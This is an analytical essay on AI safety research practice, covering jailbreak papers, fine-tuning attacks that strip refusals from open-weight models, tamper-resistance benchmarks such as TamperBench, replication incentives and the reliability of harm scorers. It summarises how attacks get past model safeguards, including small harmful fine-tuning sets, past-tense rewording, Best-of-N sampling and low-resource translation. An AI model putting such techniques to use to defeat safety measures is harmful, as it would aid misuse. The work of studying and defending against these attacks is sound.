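The essay contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, in which an attacker takes control of a program by sending it more data than it has reserved memory for. After the classic article explaining the technique, the important papers found fundamentally different ways to exploit the weakness or ways to prevent it, and researchers did not write hundreds of papers on minor variations.

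Rando wants the main conferences to accept a jailbreak paper only if it teaches something new about how security fails. A paper would qualify if it broke a defense that its developers claim is robust, or if it studied a new kind of system, such as an agent, or a new method of attack, such as manipulating a model's internal signals. A paper that slightly changes an attack to get around a developer's latest patch would not qualify, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

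In the version on ICLR Blogposts, the conference's site for such essays, Rando answered three replies from colleagues. Some said researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance and reviewers should share the responsibility. Rando agreed, but thought the essay could still encourage people to reflect before they start. Others argued that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but would rather see the newcomers work on more promising problems. The third reply was that models are becoming harder to jailbreak. Rando attributed most of this progress to closed products with many layers of protection, which outsiders cannot easily examine, and noted that people had still broken every system in some way.

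The second reply deserves more weight than Rando gives it, at least for training. A student can learn a great deal by reproducing a known attack and slightly improving it. The student could learn much the same by using the known attack to audit a model, and the audit would be more useful to the model's users. Students choose the improved attack partly because it is more likely to become a paper.

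Rando's criteria, however, would not make audits easier to publish. Running a known jailbreak on a newly released open-weight model reveals no new kind of weakness, and a popular model with poor safeguards would be an unattractive target because nobody claims it is robust. Rando is probably right that such a test makes a weak conference paper, even though it would help the model's users.

### Goals that researchers can measure

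Schwinn and colleagues object more to the difficulty of comparing attacks than to the number of them. Researchers usually measure a jailbreak's success by asking another language model whether the answer was harmful. The team cites studies in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Different developers also train their models to refuse different things. A benchmark that counts copyright violations as failures will give a low score to a model whose developer never tried to prevent them, even if its other safeguards are strong.

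One proposal is to use simpler goals for some research. A team could test whether an attack makes a model use a particular slur, which a computer can check without a judge. Or a company could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a hidden phrase, and researchers could compare how well their attacks extract the key. Because a successful input is known to exist, a failure would show a limit of the attack rather than the robustness of the model.

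They also suggest that reviewers discourage attacks that lack public code and ask for defenses to be tested against a broad set of well-documented attacks, not just the newest one. They suggest that researchers focus less on breaking the latest closed model and more on open models, on which others can repeat the experiment. They consider academics well placed for this work because academics don't sell models or defenses.

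The team acknowledges that studying only simple goals, such as getting a model to produce a slur or reveal a secret key, has a serious drawback because it might miss other weaknesses. For example, people found that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense got past the safeguards of most leading models, which automated tests had not revealed. This is less of a problem for routine audits, since an auditor can run simple tests on every version and use slower, more realistic ones on the most important models. Simple tests are also easier to repeat exactly a year later.

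### What conferences tell their reviewers

The main machine learning conferences are more open to evaluation papers in their written reviewer instructions than their reputation suggests. NeurIPS told its 2026 reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method." ICML used the same wording and added that a paper that "provides novel insights by evaluating existing methods" is equally valuable. ICLR asked whether a paper contributes new knowledge and did not require it to beat earlier results.

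An audit that taught readers something unexpected could satisfy these instructions, but one that found nothing surprising would have more trouble. ICML lists "a paper with well-known results" as one example of work that should get its lowest score, a strong reject. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but it sets a high standard of originality for these papers and requires the result to be "surprising or unexpected in some way." A finding that a new open-weight model refuses the same requests as its predecessor would normally fail that requirement.

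Security conferences emphasize novelty more in their calls for papers. IEEE S&P asked for "novel research contributions" in its *Call for Papers* for 2026 and listed "Attacks with novel insights, techniques, or results" among its topics. USENIX will judge papers for its 2027 security symposium on "originality, relevance, scientific rigor, correctness, and clarity."

The same call lists "No Replication submissions" among the main changes from the previous year. For 2026, USENIX had invited papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results" and studies of why some results fail to replicate. The new call does not explain the change. Researchers may still be able to submit a replication as an ordinary paper, but it would compete on originality with papers reporting new attacks. The 2027 call still invites reviews of existing knowledge, which can include repeated experiments.

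The rules do not put defenses at the same disadvantage. In its advice on machine learning papers, USENIX invites "novel security and privacy attacks and defenses". Its symposium also hosts the Meta-funded Internet Defense Prize, which rewards working prototypes, particularly for prevention and defense. Yet USENIX Security had the highest ratio of attacks to defenses among the four major security conferences in Zhang's count. The imbalance must therefore come mostly from what authors submit and how reviewers judge it, rather than from the official criteria.

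Security conferences check some results before or soon after publication. USENIX requires authors to share their code and data or explain why they cannot, and encourages those with accepted papers to have a committee test whether the results are reproducible. IEEE S&P has a similar program for 2027. These checks can catch broken code and missing data, but they are much narrower than an independent replication, in which a second team might try different models or stronger attacks, and nobody repeats them when the next model appears.

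### Benchmark tracks and the missing second round

NeurIPS has a separate Evaluations & Datasets track, which is the most promising place at these conferences for work resembling an audit. Its 2026 guidelines invite papers on "Reproducibility, Auditing, and Stress-Testing of Evaluations." This category includes replications of earlier evaluations, and reviewers should value negative results if the evidence is rigorous. A paper introducing a new benchmark does not have to show that anything beats an earlier method. Reviewers must also consider whether another team could run the benchmark from the paper's description.

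However, the track mainly rewards work that improves tests. Its auditing category is for papers that examine an evaluation, for example by showing that a benchmark's scores change when someone rewords the questions. A paper that only applied a sound benchmark to ten new open-weight models would need some additional insight. Similarly, the journal TMLR requires a paper to add significant value "beyond simple verification" to earn its reproducibility certificate.

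These conditions make sense for a conference or journal with limited reviewing time, since readers do not need a new article every time a model passes the same test. But they also mean that researchers get little reward for regular monitoring. A team that tested twenty open-weight models every quarter could probably publish the first round as a benchmark paper, and might publish another after several years if the results showed an interesting trend. The rounds in between would help people choose among current models but add little to the team's publication record.

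## What have repeated papers on safeguard removal added?

In late 2023, researchers showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a language model stop refusing harmful requests. Many later papers showed much the same thing with a different method, model or kind of data. The most useful ones removed safeguards to answer another question, such as whether a model was safe to release or whether a defense worked.

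### What researchers knew by the end of 2023

The main findings came quickly. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024, since updated), dates the first five attack papers to between October 4 and November 9, 2023. One team removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. Another found that even harmless training data could weaken safeguards. A third removed safeguards by training only an adapter. Researchers also removed safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closed models were vulnerable too if customers could fine-tune them.

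These papers led OpenAI, Google and other companies to filter the data that customers upload for fine-tuning, according to Huang and colleagues, and prompted researchers to develop defenses. Several later attack papers were about getting around the filters. That work can help a company that sells fine-tuning, but it matters little for open-weight models, because someone who trains a downloaded model on their own computer has no filter to get around.

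Other teams extended the finding to larger models, more languages and newer training methods. At least one result was surprising. Models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. But the basic point was soon settled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) told policymakers in *Second Key Update*, an update to the International AI Safety Report, that fewer than 100 examples can undo the unlearning of dangerous knowledge. They called methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models "immature".

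### Counting the papers

Huang and colleagues list 23 attacks and 38 defenses, with the date when each first became available.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Defenses | 3 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

One attack in the list is dated February 2024. This count treats the year as a misprint for 2025, because the list is otherwise in date order and the attack appears between two from early 2025.

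The team searched Google Scholar for terms such as "harmful fine-tuning" and followed citations from the papers it found. That search ended in September 2024, and the team added later papers separately, so the drop in defenses after 2024 may partly reflect less thorough collection. The list of defenses is selective, and the survey does not cover every way to remove safeguards. Conference schedules also affect the dates. Six defenses are dated October 5, 2024, probably because submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference became public around then.

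Attack papers became more common each year, but Huang and colleagues' list still has about five defenses for every three attacks, whereas Zhang found more attacks than defenses across AI security. Huang and colleagues developed several of the listed defenses, so they may know the defense literature better. The 23 attack papers they list include OpenAI's study of gpt-oss and the work on insecure code, so the total is a poor measure of how much these papers repeat one another.

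### A test of added value

A better test of a removal paper is whether it changed a defense, a way of measuring safety or a decision about releasing a model. As with Javier Rando's criteria for jailbreak papers, a slightly higher success rate would not be enough unless the attack broke a defense that had withstood earlier attacks. Removing the safeguards of one more ordinary model would not be enough either. The 2023 papers meet this test because companies changed their fine-tuning services in response.

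The test is easier to apply in hindsight, because a finding may take years to influence a defense. A researcher choosing a project can still use it by asking which decision, defense or measurement the result might change.

### A release decision: gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had good reason to think someone could remove the model's refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous the model could then become. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

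The team first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero, and then made the biology and hacking versions. It compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" capability threshold, and also compared the biology version with existing open-weight models.

The biology version scored below o3 on three of four internal tests and one point above it on the fourth. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. This version was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but on most tests another open model came close to the original gpt-oss. Training for hacking made little difference. Neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and the altered model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing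 its time badly or stopping too soon.

OpenAI relied on these tests to conclude that gpt-oss stayed below the same threshold, and Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model." The study therefore passes the test, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and a reassuring result cannot show whether a worrying one would have stopped the release.

The comparison with other open models probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because the team did not fine-tune the competing models. But better training data or software might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than the tests suggested. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could add a lot of risk even if each one adds only a little.

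### A measurement: tampering as a safety test

Most safety testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether altering the model gives a better estimate of the worst it can do. They took 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each treated with one of eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. They tried to recover that knowledge with five prompting attacks and six attacks that changed the model's weights or internal signals.

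The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After the most successful kind of unlearning, it answered 26%, about the same as random guessing. The best prompting attack raised this to only 28%, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. However, the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompting attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tried private prompting attacks that most of the team had not seen, fine-tuning still did at least as well in 60 versions. Developers of closed models can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve.

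Che and colleagues also found that three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in the attacks' success. If the results of a few attacks largely predict the rest, testing another variant will usually add little. But the evidence comes from a single parent model, and the fine-tuning attacks differed considerably even from one another.

### A common yardstick: TamperBench

Developers of defenses have often chosen their own attacks and scoring methods, which makes their claims hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The team tried 40 settings for each attack on each model, up to 7,560 attempts in all.

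Each model received a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. The team excluded attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. Without this rule, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help anyone. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on the general test when the team maximized harmfulness alone.

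Every model had a worst score above 0.74. One defended Llama scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Another defense, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had also cut the model's general test score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

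Some defenses did better against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. Tuning one of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score of an attacked Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense might protect people who weaken safeguards by accident, even if it would not stop a determined attacker.

The newer attacks in the benchmark also scored only slightly higher than the older ones. The strongest averaged 0.84, while ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples scored 0.82, or 0.81 with an adapter. An evaluator should include the strongest attack, but the older ones would have led to nearly the same conclusion.

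TamperBench added a way for other researchers to compare defenses on the same terms. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided computing power, and Coefficient Giving and public funders in Canada and Germany supported some of the researchers. The main results cover models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the team ran only preliminary tests on two larger ones. Running the benchmark on today's largest open models would need separate funding.

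### A defense that starts earlier

Fine-tuning can easily restore dangerous abilities when the knowledge behind them is still in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning that knowledge. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

Filtering required less than 1% of the computing operations used in training. It took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost roughly $7,900 at October 2026 rental prices. The strictest filter discarded about one document in twelve, including many harmless ones, though the team found no loss of ability on unrelated tests. The greater limitation is that a developer has to filter the data before training, and cannot repair an existing model this way without retraining it.

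The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the team's comparison defenses withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

Filtering failed when the team put the relevant information in the prompt, because the models could still answer questions about a scientific abstract, as a model with a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already find the right paper may gain little from the model. Filtering also appears less effective against behavior that requires no specialized knowledge, such as writing abusive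 text.

Even the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the computing required would not deter many attackers. Good training data might be harder to get. The research collection that supplied the attack data, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to create. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether getting such data would be a serious obstacle.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest. The details of a filter may matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish enough of them to compare filters precisely.

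O'Brien and colleagues tested their own defense, filtering training data, on small models with multiple-choice questions. Hossain and colleagues concentrated on defenses that train models to refuse, though TamperBench can also test models trained on filtered data. Because the filtered models are public, another team could attack them and publish the results. Those results would be valuable whether the defense held or failed, since developers need to know whether filtering is worth paying for before they train their next model.

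### Weighing the benefits against the help to attackers

Supporters of repeated attack research can point to *Deep Ignorance*, which turned to the training data partly because researchers kept breaking defenses that developers add later. Attack projects also train newcomers and can expose a weak defense before anyone relies on it. Huang and colleagues report that researchers tried other designs because tests showed that early defenses worked only with certain fine-tuning settings.

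This is a strong argument for attacking defenses but a weaker one for inventing more attacks. Hossain and colleagues exposed the defenses' weaknesses mostly by using known attacks with carefully chosen settings. Newcomers can learn from that kind of work too, and its results might affect whether a developer adopts a defense.

The research can also help people who make unsafe derivatives, thousands of which are already on Hugging Face. A paper that raises an attack's success rate from 82% to 84% would help them little, because the older method already works. A method that needs less skill or money would help them more, especially if it came with finished software.

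By that standard, TamperBench carries some risk, because its public toolkit includes attacks as well as tests and can search for settings that remove safeguards without damaging the model. Its benefits probably outweigh this risk, since simple removal tools such as Heretic are already available and developers of defenses lacked a common test.

Researchers can also publish a result without everything needed to repeat the harm. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their methods, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out. Withholding material makes replication harder, so it is easiest to justify when the material would mainly help attackers. If a paper only shows another way to remove safeguards from an open model that has no defense against their removal, the benefit is so small that even modest help to attackers is a good reason to choose a different project.

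## How long does a safety finding about one model version stay useful?

A safety finding about an open-weight model stays true for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights, but it is useful only while people run that version in much the same way as the testers did. That can be a few months or several years, depending on the model. Researchers get little credit for repeating an old test on a small model, even though it is inexpensive.

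### A true finding about an old version

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested RepNoise, a defense that is supposed to stop fine-tuning from restoring a model's harmful answers. They used the developers' published model file, data and code, and reproduced the original results when they kept the original settings.

Nobody can do this with a hosted model after its owner has replaced it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated scoring, left out closed models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice.

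Old open versions also remain available alongside new ones. While Qi and colleagues were working, the developers of TAR, a defense that later failed in TamperBench, released a second version of their model because they had found a mistake in the training data. Qi and colleagues tested both versions and found that the second fixed a weakness in the first but often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Their findings about the first version were still true, but anyone who had switched to the second needed new findings.

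### Successor releases

Suppose that a paper comes out eight months after its authors test a model, and that the developer releases a new version every four months. Then

successors released by publication = publication delay ÷ release interval = 8 ÷ 4 = 2.

The model is two versions old when readers first see the result.

The answer is different when calculated from the actual release dates of Alibaba's Qwen models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates Qwen2.5 to September 2024, Qwen3 to April 2025 and Qwen3.5 to February 2026, so the average interval was 8.5 months. Hossain and colleagues posted TamperBench, which includes tests of Qwen3, in February 2026 and presented it at KDD, a data mining conference, that August. At that average rate, Alibaba would release about 0.7 successors during the six-month delay (6 ÷ 8.5).

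But this calculation starts too late, because Qwen3 was already ten months old when the paper appeared online. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that same month. Counting from Qwen3's release to the conference gives 16 ÷ 8.5, or about 1.9 successors. This figure excludes smaller updates, such as the 2507 versions of Qwen3. By September 2026, Mu (2026) was using a derivative of Qwen3.8 in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*.

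Anyone could read TamperBench in February, so faster peer review would have made little difference to people choosing a model. Most of the 16 months had passed by then. An auditor with tests ready to run could avoid much of that delay, but a team developing a new benchmark usually cannot.

### How quickly users move

People who use hosted models can switch quickly. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models running on other companies' computers, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so some people may still have been using Meta's Llama models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the traffic by January. A finding about Llama that took eight months to publish could have missed nearly all of its OpenRouter users.

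Total downloads of Llama models rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, even though Llama had already disappeared from OpenRouter's top ten. Almost a third of all the downloads counted since November 2023 came in those six months. Automated software tests account for some of these downloads. In August 2025, Lambert and Brand also stopped filtering out unusual spikes, which may exaggerate the rise.

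Still, old models remain in wide circulation. In May 2026, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which dates from July 2024, had the most total downloads of any model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Academics most often test small models like this one, so some of their findings may stay useful longer than the pace of new releases suggests.

An auditor can partly predict which models will stay in use. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads since release by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. This ratio fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after 90 days for MiniMax M2.1, while for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b it was 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. Waiting a month or two before starting an expensive audit could prevent some wasted work, but early users would not have the results.

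### Changed software, compressed files and fine-tuning

The same weights can behave differently in different software. TAR's developers tried to make a model forget dangerous biology, and the first version of the model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format of the parent model, Llama 3, and judged the full written answers instead of the first word, the score rose above 45%. Chat software normally adds this format automatically, so the original result was a poor guide to what a user would see.

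Compression can also mean that the model people test is not the one they run. By May 2026, an 8-bit copy of Z.ai's GLM-5 had 7.9 million downloads. The uncompressed original was not among the ten most-downloaded models of its size, so it had at most 3.8 million, the tenth model's total. An audit of the original would therefore have covered the less popular version. The 8-bit copy might behave almost identically, but compression can impair safeguards, so the copy has to be tested too.

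Fine-tuning can change a model more. TAR is a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned to remove dangerous knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that the original Llama gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests in a general safety test, compared with 30% for the first TAR version and 19% for the second. The fine-tuning had apparently made the model less likely to refuse other harmful requests.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a similar effect. After Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on such data, it averaged 0.35 on their 0-to-1 harmfulness scale, compared with 0.85 after deliberately harmful tampering. Both figures come from the most harmful settings the team found, so most well-meaning users would probably see a smaller effect.

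### Changed scoring methods

A finding can lose its value even if the model doesn't change, because researchers may discover that the original scoring was wrong. One early paper reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found that most of the answers were vague or incoherent. The earlier paper had printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full answers contained nothing usable.

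Souly and colleagues then paid five people to rate 1,361 answers that models gave to harmful requests under 17 kinds of jailbreak. They compared these ratings with automated scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The crudest scorer, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, overstated harm by an average of 0.48. The team's own scorer, StrongREJECT, overstated it by an average of 0.01. The gap arose partly because jailbreaks often made models less capable as well as less cautious.

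Many researchers adopted StrongREJECT, but it has limits too. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers collected 6,642 answers that a version of StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. By their counts, people agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper attaches the 22% to the harmless answers, but its counts and its chart of the ratings show that it belongs to the harmful ones.)

Some attacks give a scorer many chances to make a mistake. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps an answer that the scorer flags as harmful. If a scorer wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries is more than 99.99%. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

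They also tested four other scorers on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and found them little better than guessing. HarmBench's scorer was right as little as 45% of the time for one combination of model and attack. Yet Mu found that the same scorer matched human judgments on 88% of 400 answers. Mu's sample included plain refusals, which are easy to score, whereas the first study used only answers that StrongREJECT had already rated harmful, rightly or wrongly.

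Mu compared six scorers. In a second set of 330 answers, which excluded refusals, people counted 73 successful jailbreaks. The published percentages imply that the best scorer, JADES, counted 77 and made 16 errors. JailbreakBench's scorer made 48 errors but still counted 85, because its false alarms and misses partly canceled out. Two scorers can therefore report similar success rates while disagreeing about which answers were harmful. This matters more for comparing attacks than for estimating a rough overall rate.

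Researchers can limit this kind of decay by saving the model's answers. Another team can then score them with a newer method without running the model again. If the first team published only a success rate, the second team has to repeat the whole experiment.

### Two defenses that failed a retest

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, called TAR the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered, which included fine-tuning for up to 5,000 steps. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

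RepNoise's code always presented the training examples in the same order, so each attack had only one possible result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

They also repeated three of TAR's original attacks five times each. The developers had reported that two failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the original Llama's score. Counting the best of five runs is fair because an attacker can also try five times and keep the best result. The average would be a better guide to the risk of someone weakening the safeguards by accident.

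Qi and colleagues found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the first steps of fine-tuning changed the weights so much that they damaged the model. An attacker who started with smaller changes avoided the problem. The retest also showed that TAR made the model much worse at mathematics, a side effect the original evaluation had missed. Llama solved 74% of a set of school mathematics problems, but neither version of TAR solved more than 5%.

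The two teams were in contact. Tamirisa's paper thanks members of Qi's team for useful discussions, and Qi's team focused on the second version of TAR at its developers' request.

These results soon became dated as findings about particular models. Meta had released Llama 3.1 before the TAR paper appeared, and it released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month Qi's team presented the retest at ICLR. The lesson about method has lasted longer. Defenses still failed in 2026 when Hossain and colleagues tried many attack settings on each model. *TamperTest*, another 2026 framework for testing resistance to tampering, measures safety throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

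### Why researchers seldom repeat others' work

ICLR accepted *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which shows that a replication can get into a leading conference. It helped that the study overturned prominent claims. If both defenses it tested had held, the paper would have been harder to publish because reviewers look for new insights. Researchers can't know the result when they start a replication, so they risk doing work that is hard to publish.

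*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes several other deterrents. One researcher found that a paper had made a new training method look good by comparing it with a badly tuned older one. The researcher posted about it on Twitter but never wrote a paper because they believed other researchers would not value one. A published critique of another well-known paper received only 2% as many citations as the original. Junior researchers who cannot reproduce a famous laboratory's result may also face unfair criticism or doubt themselves.

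Conferences also have few ways to correct the record. Journals can retract papers or attach corrections, but the largest machine learning conferences generally leave that to the authors. ICLR allows public comments on papers, though few readers see them. Critics therefore often turn to blogs and social media, where an argument's success may depend more on the critic's following than on the evidence.

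Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that these claims rest partly on anecdotes. Several of their examples also come from disputes they took part in. They still identify a real gap, because readers of the original paper can't be expected to search social media for its errors.

### Tracks, certificates and grants

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a separate track for papers that challenge earlier work. The criticized authors would take part in the review, and researchers could also submit critiques of their own papers. A conference would probably start with a pilot.

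Such a track would make refutations more rewarding but might do little for confirmations. The proposal covers reproducibility, but its name and its focus on influential papers favor cases where someone finds an error. A company choosing a model also benefits from learning that an old result still holds. A better track would accept replications based on the importance of the claim and the quality of the plan, before anyone knows the result.

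The Machine Learning Reproducibility Conference already publishes this kind of work, but Schaeffer and colleagues say it is relatively infrequent and less well known than the main conferences. The NeurIPS evaluations track and TMLR's reproducibility certificate also recognize some replications, though their rules don't show how often researchers submit them. USENIX has stopped inviting replications.

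Grants could help even without new tracks, because they pay researchers before the result is known. Computing for a small replication is cheap. Qi's team ran three attacks on TAR five times each, and fifteen ten-hour runs of full fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $820 at October 2026 rental prices. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human ratings, or about $1.84 per answer, so rating 1,000 answers would add about $1,840. A month of work by an engineer earning $120,000 a year would cost $10,000, far more than the computing and ratings combined.

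A funder could create a small fund for replicating influential results, with a short application and a requirement to publish whatever the outcome. Applicants would then not have to present a replication as a new method or benchmark. Replications on very large models would need much bigger grants to cover computing costs.

### Automated reruns

AI agents could reduce staff time, which is the largest cost. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent plans how to reproduce a published jailbreak, another writes the code and a third checks it. The system reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, or about 14 hours in total. It reproduced eight of them from the paper alone, without the original code.

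The reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 16 points below to 20 points above. Because the high and low results mostly canceled out, the reproduced rates were only 0.26 points higher on average, which makes the match look closer than it was.

The procedure is also biased toward high results. If a reproduction fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another agent looked for the problem and tried again, and the system kept the new version if it scored at least as well as the old one. A result that was 10 points too high did not trigger this check. This is reasonable for building working copies of attacks, but it is a poor way to find exaggerated claims. Independent replicators would investigate large differences in both directions.

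The agents also followed each paper's definition of success where they could. If the original scorer counted useless answers as harmful, a faithful reproduction would repeat the mistake. The Scots Gaelic attack might have passed this kind of reproduction.

Fang and colleagues partly addressed this by running all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same scorer. That makes the attacks easier to compare, although a shared scorer can still be wrong. Only four of the ten models were open-weight, and the newest of those, gpt-oss-120b, dates from August 2025. Because the code is already written, adding newer models would mainly require money for computing and someone to check a sample of the answers.

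## What do security companies gain from publishing tests of open models?

Security companies publish free tests of famous AI models because the press covers the tests and some readers later buy products that test or filter models. Sales of these products pay for quick public tests and, recently, for some monthly ones. This business also encourages companies to pick models in the news and stress alarming results.

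### From a free report to a sale

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on January 20, 2025. Eleven days later Cisco, an American company that sells network equipment and security software, announced that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. The test cost less than $50. SecurityWeek covered the results, and so did Fortune (2025), within two days of the announcement.

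Cisco said its testing method resembled the one in AI Defense, a product it sells, and advised businesses to use "third-party guardrails", meaning outside software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. AI Defense tests customers' models with attacks that Cisco's researchers keep updating, and provides such guardrails once the models are in use. Cisco also has a free edition of AI Defense, so a reader of the free report can try the product before paying.

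Publishing tests as advertising avoids the free-rider problem that stops companies from buying a shared audit. Cisco does not need readers to split the cost, because the report promotes its security products and Cisco wants as many readers as possible. Alspach (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*, describes surging demand for securing AI applications and agents in the first half of the year.

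But advertising has to make a problem look serious, and a finding that R1 was about as safe as its rivals would have given readers less reason to buy a filter. A filter mainly helps a company that offers a model to customers, since a criminal can run the model without one. Cisco's reports measure how unmodified models respond to hostile users and don't cover what happens after someone removes the safeguards.

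### Two Cisco reports and a government evaluation

In November 2025, Cisco published a larger comparison. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models with AI Validation, which Cisco sells as part of AI Defense. Between the two Cisco reports, the US government's testing center, CAISI, evaluated R1 and two later DeepSeek models (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

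| | Cisco, January 2025 | CAISI, September 2025 | Cisco, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek R1 and several others, including OpenAI's o1-preview | Three from DeepSeek and four from US developers | Eight open-weight models from eight developers |
| Size of the test | 50 prompts per model | 19 benchmarks | 1,024 single prompts per model, plus 499 conversations |
| Source of the questions | A public benchmark | Public benchmarks, and private ones built with universities and agencies | Cisco's private collection, for the single prompts |
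| Sponsor's interest | Selling AI Defense | Promoting American AI | Selling AI Defense |
| Later versions | No repeat of the same test | R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1 in one evaluation | A leaderboard from March 2026, which adds new models |

### What 50 failures in 50 prompts can prove

For the R1 test, Cisco drew 50 prompts at random from the 400 in HarmBench. It used an automated method to try to get each model to comply with each prompt, and software to assess whether the method had succeeded, with some human checking.

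Suppose that the method would work on a share p of all such prompts. The chance of 50 successes in a row is then p⁵⁰. A 95% confidence interval leaves out values of p that would make this result less than 2.5% likely, so its lower limit is

p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93.

The result is therefore consistent with a true rate between about 93% and 100% for prompts like these. Cisco could have removed this uncertainty by running all 400 prompts, for less than $400 at the same price per prompt.

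The figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet the problem. Every HarmBench prompt is a request for something harmful. If one in 10,000 real requests were harmful, a model that complied with every harmful request would still give a harmful answer to only one request in 10,000. Cisco also counted a failure whenever its method found any way to get a harmful answer, so the model might have refused the same request if someone had made it plainly.

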